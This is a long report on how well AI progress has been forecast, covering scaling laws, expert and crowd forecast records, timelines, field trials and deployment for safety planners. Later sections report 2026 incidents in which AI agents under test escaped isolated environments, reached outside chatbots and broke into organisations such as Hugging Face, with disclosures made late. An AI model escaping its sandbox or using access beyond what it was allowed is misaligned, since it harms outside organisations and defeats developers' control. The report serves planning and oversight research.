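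*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the near-best score that post-trained models reach at each level of pre-training compute, and checks whether that limit changes over time. For a safety planner, this limit is probably a better forecasting target than the average model's score, since the most capable version may be the one that causes harm.

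### How far ahead the tests went

Most of these experiments measure distance in compute rather than years.

| Test | What changed between the data and the prediction | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4's loss | About 10,000 times more compute | Most of one training run |
| Ruan and colleagues, published formulas | Newer models, some of them more capable | Up to 4 months |
| Pimpale and colleagues, test on past models | Later release dates | As little as 2 months |
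| Pimpale and colleagues, published forecast | Later release dates | About 11 months |

None of these tests covers even two years, and some of the newer work doesn't test predictions over time. For example, *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports good predictions for models that spanned a thousandfold range of compute, but this only shows how well the formula works across model sizes.

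A prediction across a large increase in compute isn't necessarily a long-range forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from small models across a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in the largest pre-training runs doubles about every nine months, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years. But the small models used the same methods as GPT-4, so OpenAI didn't have to predict ten years of new ideas.

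New results can overturn a scaling law quickly. In 2020, researchers published a law for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the law relied on models whose training hadn't finished, which made larger models with less training look better than they were. By 2022, the Chinchilla experiments had shown that most large models of the time needed far more data for their size. A planner who used the 2020 law to predict how companies would train models in 2023 would have been wrong about the balance between model size and data, so any forecast of abilities based on that prediction would have started from a mistake.

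Rare behaviour needs another kind of forecast. If a model does something dangerous once in a million queries, a test with a thousand queries will almost certainly miss it, but ten million users asking one question a day would trigger it about ten times daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, then uses the highest of those probabilities to predict what will happen in wider use. A company can use this method to spot a danger before releasing a model, but only after training it.

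In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If companies did this for every large model, outsiders could start to measure how fast the prediction errors grow from one year to the next. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

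## The record of expert and crowd forecasts over one to five years

Human forecasters can use information that a trend line leaves out, such as doubts about a test or news of a coming model. Several groups have made forecasts about AI since 2021, and enough of their questions have resolved to judge their accuracy. Most of these questions were about test scores one to three years ahead.

### Steinhardt's contest on two hard tests

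In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The tests included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

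*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the forecasts from a contest with the results for June 2022. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video test and somewhat slower on recognising deliberately altered images.

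The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025, so they were wrong about the date by roughly three years. But the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% for the closing date would have been slightly too high.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made them look overconfident. That limit doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which could enter any distribution. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

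Forecasts for June 2023 were better. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022, and the MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he points out that his good record covers only two questions. He was also right partly for the wrong reasons, because he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data.

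### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting other events) to forecast threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 that have closed. For the AI questions, it gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

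| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on the same language models improving, so anyone who underestimated the models would probably get every question wrong. The superforecasters may therefore have made one large mistake rather than four. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the implied chance of all four would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, so the superforecasters still did badly.

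Some of the error came from forecasters not keeping up with the news. When superforecasters first answered, around July 2022, they gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. AI's score had just jumped from 7% to 50%, and according to Steinhardt they hadn't taken this into account.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Assuming no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH, but it did well overall because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation.

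### One year ahead, for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range that should contain the true answer 80% of the time.

| Question | At the time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
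|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
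| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On average across the five tests, 81% of respondents' intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. This is very good calibration, but fewer than four in ten respondents gave a usable interval. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, and the 81% average may still be based on the lower score.

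The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast depended partly on when forecasters answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was well below the eventual result before the announcement and slightly above it afterwards, so a forecaster who answered a few weeks early would have looked much less skilled.

Some respondents hadn't extrapolated from earlier Cybench scores. Others thought companies would hide good results on a hacking test to avoid scrutiny. The statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was also too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

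The largest forecasting error was on revenue. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, and the companies' actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even if respondents had known this and expected revenue to triple, their forecast of $19.2 billion would have been too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

### Fifteen hard programming problems

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, the institute asked what the best score would be on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2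 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. This apparently matched the 2030 forecast about five years early.

A reader's comment on the article makes this less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. Each problem was worth nearly seven percentage points, so the 14% forecast amounted to about two problems. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar ones, a score of five would be consistent with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%.

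The 14% forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best score on any set. That error is weaker evidence about whether the experts misjudged programming ability as a whole.

### AI 2027 and forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes how AI could automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. He also said that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, and that they accepted this because specific predictions are useful.

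The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

The individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of the predicted June. METR's 80% task horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the team's central model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

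The overall grade also depends on how the scores are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged within each category before combining the categories. Giving every prediction equal weight would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research scored badly, mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this had arguably made the grade too harsh. The team graded its own predictions, but it published them and the results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

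Between 2025 and 2026, Metaculus users also moved their forecast date for "weakly general AI" later. The question is still open, so the revision doesn't show that the earlier date was wrong.

### Test scores and real-world change

Epoch AI quotes a popular view that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but take as long to become useful as people with long timelines expect. If that were right, funders could trust aggressive forecasts of test scores while discounting aggressive forecasts of real-world effects.

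The record gives this only weak support. Forecasters did underestimate scores on MATH, MMLU and Cybench, and they overestimated public concern about AI. The tournament's participants also overestimated green technology, with median forecasts for direct air carbon capture in 2024 at least 30 times the real amount. But forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified twice, and the survey's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did. A grader of *AI 2027* later wrote on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved even further ahead of the scenario.

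There are too few real-world questions to settle the matter. The 421 people in the sample all answered the same few questions about the same year, so one surprise could make nearly all of them wrong together. Most were fairly junior and had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

Another bias arises because forecasts that were too low can be proved wrong sooner than those that were too high, so they are overrepresented among the forecasts that have already failed. A forecast that AI will score 14% by the end of 2026 fails as soon as a model scores 33%, but a forecast of 60% can't fail until the deadline. Similarly, the Olympiad question closed in 2025 because AI had reached gold-medal level. If progress had been slow, the question would still be open and missing from the accuracy figures.

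Real-world forecasts are also harder to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks predictions made for that year. One, that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, came true, since several systems got perfect scores. Another was that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. *Hurtling through 2026* calls this prediction ambiguous because AI agents had proved new results, but people disagreed about whether the agents could explain them well enough to write the paper.

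### Accuracy over longer distances

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in his early work that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. In a 2023 study, he and his colleagues examined forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years about slow-changing subjects in world politics. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. How far ahead people can make useful forecasts seems to depend on the subject.

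Within AI too, some things may be easier to forecast than others. LEAP's median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public expected 83. Data centres take years to plan and build, so forecasters can observe some of that work before the capacity exists. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, by contrast, the median expert expected a score of 33% by 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, but the data centre forecast looks like a safer basis for a five-year plan.

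Nobody can yet measure how the accuracy of AI forecasts changes with how far ahead they are made. The tournament's next large group of questions closes in 2030, eight years after people answered them. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so for now, results over one or two years give little help in choosing which long-range views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the tests than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily have been chance.

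### Why current timelines disagree

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI fully automates coding | 2029 |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | AI fully automates coding | Early 2030s |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2030 |
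| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Definitions explain some of the spread. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a date for the full automation of labour 69 years later than for machines that can do every task, because full automation also requires employers to use the machines. Sarma and colleagues say that asking about the same event in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a shift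 more than twice as long as a five-year planning horizon.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Fully automating coding is a much narrower achievement, so Kokotajlo's 2029 forecast for coding and the LEAP experts' 2050 forecast for AGI could both be right.

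LEAP's dates also assume that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it does happen, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not would be later than 2050.

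But differences in definition can't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Digest respondents and the AI Impacts researchers were asked about almost the same event, yet their central dates were 17 years apart. The surveys took place a little over a year apart, which may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from differences between the two groups who answered.

The experts may also put less weight on recent trends than other forecasters do. In spring 2026, when METR's 80% task horizon stood at 1.5 hours, LEAP's median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, METR's slowest estimate for the 50% task horizon, it would reach eight hours in August 2027, so the expert forecast implies a sharp slowdown. The same experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

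The wording of another LEAP question could mislead readers as well as respondents. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match. A panellist who was sure that 30% would choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they saw no chance of it winning a majority, so the answer isn't a 30% probability of rapid progress. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after criticism of how it had reported the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) also objects that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which left no good option for anyone who expected less.

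A single median leaves out a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A funder who looks only at the spread of the experts' best guesses would miss the uncertainty within each expert's forecast.

Forecasters also influence each other. One tournament participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) shows that most of the forecasters it tracks moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Bengio and colleagues drew on the Forecasting Research Institute's work for their own scenarios, so a planner who reads both is not getting two fully independent opinions.

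### What laboratory forecasters have at stake

Hypermind typically pays forecasters under a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best expected result when they state what they believe. One such rule penalises a forecast by the square of its error. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they forecast 70%, and 0.30 if they forecast 100%.

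The heads of AI companies face no such penalty, and saying that powerful AI is near may help them attract investors, staff and government attention. They may also sincerely believe it, and they have seen models that outsiders haven't. Good information can also keep people from answering questions in forecasting contests. One participant in both Hypermind and the tournament skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

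Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* praises the company for making a prediction at all but criticizes it for being vague. Some statements by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a probability above 50%, and others suggested one closer to 25%. Amodei had also predicted that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025, and Redwood Research judged that this hadn't come true.

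In late 2025, Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far faster than the trend. It expected the trend to bring METR's 80% task horizon to three hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached three hours in May, so this sceptical forecast was too slow by more than seven months. But that doesn't mean progress is on schedule for Anthropic's date of early 2027. In Redwood Research's timeline for Anthropic's forecast, by September 2026 AI would have to complete most engineering tasks that take people many months. OpenAI estimates that its own agents still fail more than half of research tasks that take two to four hours.

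Redwood Research proposes counting Anthropic's forecast as wrong if AI clearly can't automate AI research, other remote scientific work or most remote office work by the start of July 2027. But if Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, one miss would be weak evidence about its calibration.

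## What deployment data, field trials and incidents show about risk inside the window

Planners might hope that deployment is easier to foresee than capability, because a new model can double a test score overnight, while a hospital takes months to buy and install software, and outsiders can often see it happening. AISI's 2024 grants call allows a partial check on this, because it listed five things AISI expected in the near term, and the two-year mark of its window passed in October 2026.

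### The five expectations two years later

All five expectations look correct so far. AISI expected more sectors of the economy to adopt AI, and Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 people were using it in healthcare, scientific research and education. At least 700 million people used the leading systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than 10% did.

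AISI also expected models to become able to act for their users. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's agent Claude Code made about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, a large code-sharing site.

The evidence on audio and video is less direct. Bengio and colleagues say that AI is good at generating photorealistic images and that criminals use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail. But they have little systematic data on how common or serious these crimes are.

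AISI thought models might also become more personalised. OpenAI made ChatGPT more personalised in 2025 by letting it draw on a user's past conversations.

The last expectation was that AI systems would interact with each other more often. Some programmers now run several agents at once. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes an unintended case from September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached another organisation's chatbot.

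All five of AISI's expectations were correct, but they are weaker evidence of foresight than they would be if AISI had attached quantities to them. Its expectation that AI use was "likely to grow" would have been just as correct with 50 million weekly users in 2026, whereas a forecast of at least 500 million could have been wrong. Planners also can't use the list to estimate severity, since better AI-generated video is compatible with fraud losses rising by 10% or tenfold.

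### Wide use and small measured effects

Counting users is much easier than measuring what AI changes. AISI's sample problem statement cited OpenAI's claim that more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America by revenue, used GPT-4. A company where ten people draft emails with a chatbot counts the same in that figure as one that has rebuilt its customer service around it. The claim is therefore compatible with research in Denmark, cited by Sarma and colleagues, which found that AI had had minimal effect on the wider economy by early 2024.

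One explanation economists give for such gaps is the productivity J-curve. Companies that adopt a new general-purpose technology first have to retrain staff and reorganise work, so the benefits show up in economic statistics only years later. Weak early data is therefore hard to interpret, because a technology that will transform the economy in 15 years can look the same at the start as one that never will.

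Effects on individual tasks vary a lot too. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 completed more tasks and did them better when the tasks were within the model's abilities. On work outside those abilities, they did substantially worse than consultants without it. The second result is a concern for safety planners because a doctor or lawyer who can't tell when a task is beyond the model's abilities could also rely on it and do worse work.

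### Will AI spread slowly?

The best-known case for slow diffusion is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Sarma and colleagues cite for the view that AI's economic effects may lag well behind its abilities. Factories and robots take years to build, regulators have to approve new uses, organisations have to change how they work, and workers and the public may resist. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy, and people who hold this view often expect AI to do so in the 2040s or later, even if very capable models arrive much sooner.

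People usually reply that software agents face fewer barriers because they can work on the computers a company already has. A sufficiently capable agent might also adapt to how the organisation works, learn on the job and fix some of the problems that slow its adoption, and competition would push companies to use it. Sarma and colleagues think this disagreement may be hard to settle without seeing how systems far more capable than today's perform in real organisations.

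The reply seems stronger for some barriers than for others. A clever agent could make it easier to connect to an old database, but it can't change the law on who is liable when a patient dies. The reply also seems stronger for work done entirely on a computer. In early 2025, only 44% of the programmers in a METR trial had ever used Cursor, a popular AI code editor. Within a year, 30–50% of those in METR's next trial said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The two groups were mostly different people, but the results still suggest that programming habits can change in months rather than decades.

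Slow diffusion of AI would give planners more time to deal with over-reliance on it, but would protect much less against misuse by a small group.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the obvious example of misuse by a few people. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. But a model that answers exam questions about virology may be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

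Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Their 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions beyond safety training and a short course on using AI, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each came from.

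Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

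Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

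Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. Both predictions were far too high, but the ratio between them, with AI making success 2.25 times as likely, is still inside the interval. The trial is therefore better evidence that the forecasters underestimated how hard the work was than that they overestimated the help from AI.

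Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, whereas experts know both. The models often gave wrong answers on one task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

### Experienced programmers

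The first careful trial in software, where AI models are much stronger, had an even more surprising result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one.

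The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut. Even afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

This result adds to the weak evidence that people overestimate AI's practical effects and underestimate its test scores. It is also a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers report how much time AI saves them. But the projects were large and mature, with strict quality standards and programmers who knew the code extremely well, so the 19% figure may not apply to someone starting a new app. Becker and colleagues said that later models might speed up the same programmers.

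METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including 10 from the first. The change in task time is negative when AI made people faster:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new data unreliable, and both later intervals include zero effect. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Others left out the tasks where they expected AI to help most, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one.

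A trial like this needs people willing to work without AI, and they become harder to find as adoption spreads. The method therefore works less well as the effect it measures becomes more important. Benchmarks have a similar problem, since they stop being useful once the best models have saturated them.

### What mid-2025 models can show about later ones

The biology trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By the end of November 2026, the newest models had come out about a year and a half after most of those in the trial.

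The trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices little or no help, but the next model might make a difference. A finding of clear help would have stayed current much longer, because later models with the same access would almost certainly help at least as much. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since newer biology tools make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using AI.

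Other findings should last longer. The 6.6% success rate in the internet group shows how hard the work is for a novice without AI, and a new language model won't change that. The need for practical laboratory skill will probably also remain an obstacle for a while, although more automated equipment could reduce that need.

The programming trials show how quickly a result can go out of date. A funder who read the first one in July 2025 might reasonably have decided that coding agents would matter little for several years. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up, although it couldn't say by how much.

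The biology trial took nearly eight months from its first session to publication, not counting design and fundraising. At that pace, a funder with a two-year planning horizon could see results from at most three such trials, run back to back. Starting a new trial with every major model would give more up-to-date answers but need many more volunteers and laboratories.

### Harm before release

The incidents of 2026 raised a different problem for anyone who plans around deployment. In July, OpenAI models in an internal test got onto the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models ran without the usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had meant them to stay in an isolated test environment.

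The harm came from systems being tested before public release. A planning horizon counted from the release date would have missed it, as would any forecast based on how quickly customers adopt AI.

AISI's list had a similar gap. Its five expectations covered uptake, what models would be able to do and how people would use them, but not what might go wrong inside a company that was still testing a model. One of its example questions asked which threats from agents "cannot be addressed with pre-deployment measures". That was sensible in 2024, but it treats the period before deployment as the time when developers deal with danger rather than the time when they might cause it. AISI's window did cover how AI would "develop and be deployed", so a proposal about accidents during testing might have fitted within it.

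KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and September that resemble the Hugging Face case. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. If each break-in happened in a single run, that is one break-in per 47,000 runs, and a company that reviewed 5,000 runs would have had only about a 10% chance of finding one. This estimate is rough because a model can break into an outside system only if the test set-up lets it reach one.

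Outsiders often hear about these incidents late. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and only after questions from the Wall Street Journal. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A planner relying on public reports would have counted far fewer of these incidents in June 2026 than in November. Some cases may never be settled. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, but it couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

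### Decisions that change the dates

The incidents also led companies to change their plans. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay was partly due to the model's greater persistence in completing tasks, which made it more useful but which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

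OpenAI had already stopped training its most capable models the week before, because an agent had reached an outside chatbot. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments, then fixed the several weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. On 17 November, OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

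Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. It moved the start of its next model's training from November to January (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution rather than a response to a particular incident. He said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse, and gave no date for releasing them.

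| Decision | Length | Share of a two-year planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training | 11 days | 1.5% |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, then releases GPT-6.2 Astra | 50 days | 7% |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | About 6 weeks | 6% |
| Anthropic holds back the general release of some models | No end date | Unknown |

The delays with known lengths are short compared with even a two-year planning horizon. If task horizons double every four months, six weeks of progress lengthens them by about 27%, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurement of a single model. A funder that had planned for 2028 would have no reason to change its plans because of any one of these delays.

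Repeated delays could matter more. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If a company built four such models over two years and lost the full waiting period each time, the delays would total 8 to 12 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because other research could continue during the wait.

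Deployment therefore looks easier to predict than capability only in very general terms. In 2024, AISI could safely expect more people to use AI by 2026. But to predict when a particular model would reach the public, it would have had to foresee the July breach, how companies would react to it and the commercial pressure to carry on. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and Amodei described his company's delays as costly.

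Holding back a release also doesn't remove every risk. It keeps the model away from criminals who might misuse it, but the model still exists inside the company, and the breach of Hugging Face began inside a company. Cutting off internet access during training addresses the danger of a breach from inside more directly, provided the barrier works better than the ones that failed in July and September.

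## Safety programmes that were built on an assumed trajectory

Misjudging the pace of AI progress over several years can upset a safety programme's plans. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. In November 2025, ARIA said it had dropped the programme's machine-learning phase because frontier AI had improved faster than it expected.

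### ARIA's plan in early 2024

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a way to use powerful AI without having to trust it. If an AI system designed a controller for an electricity grid, for example, experts and AI assistants would write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety requirement. The requirement might be a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller hurts someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Another AI would then search for a proof that the controller meets the requirement. A program simple enough for people to verify by hand would check the proof, and nobody would switch on the controller unless the proof passed.

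Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". The AI that searches for proofs does not have to be reliable, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. The weak point is the model of the grid, which people have to audit, because a proof based on a model that omits storms does not show that the grid is safe during one.

The programme had three parts:

- tooling, meaning a language for writing the models and software for storing them and checking proofs
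- machine learning, to adapt frontier models so that they could help write the models, find the proofs and train the controllers
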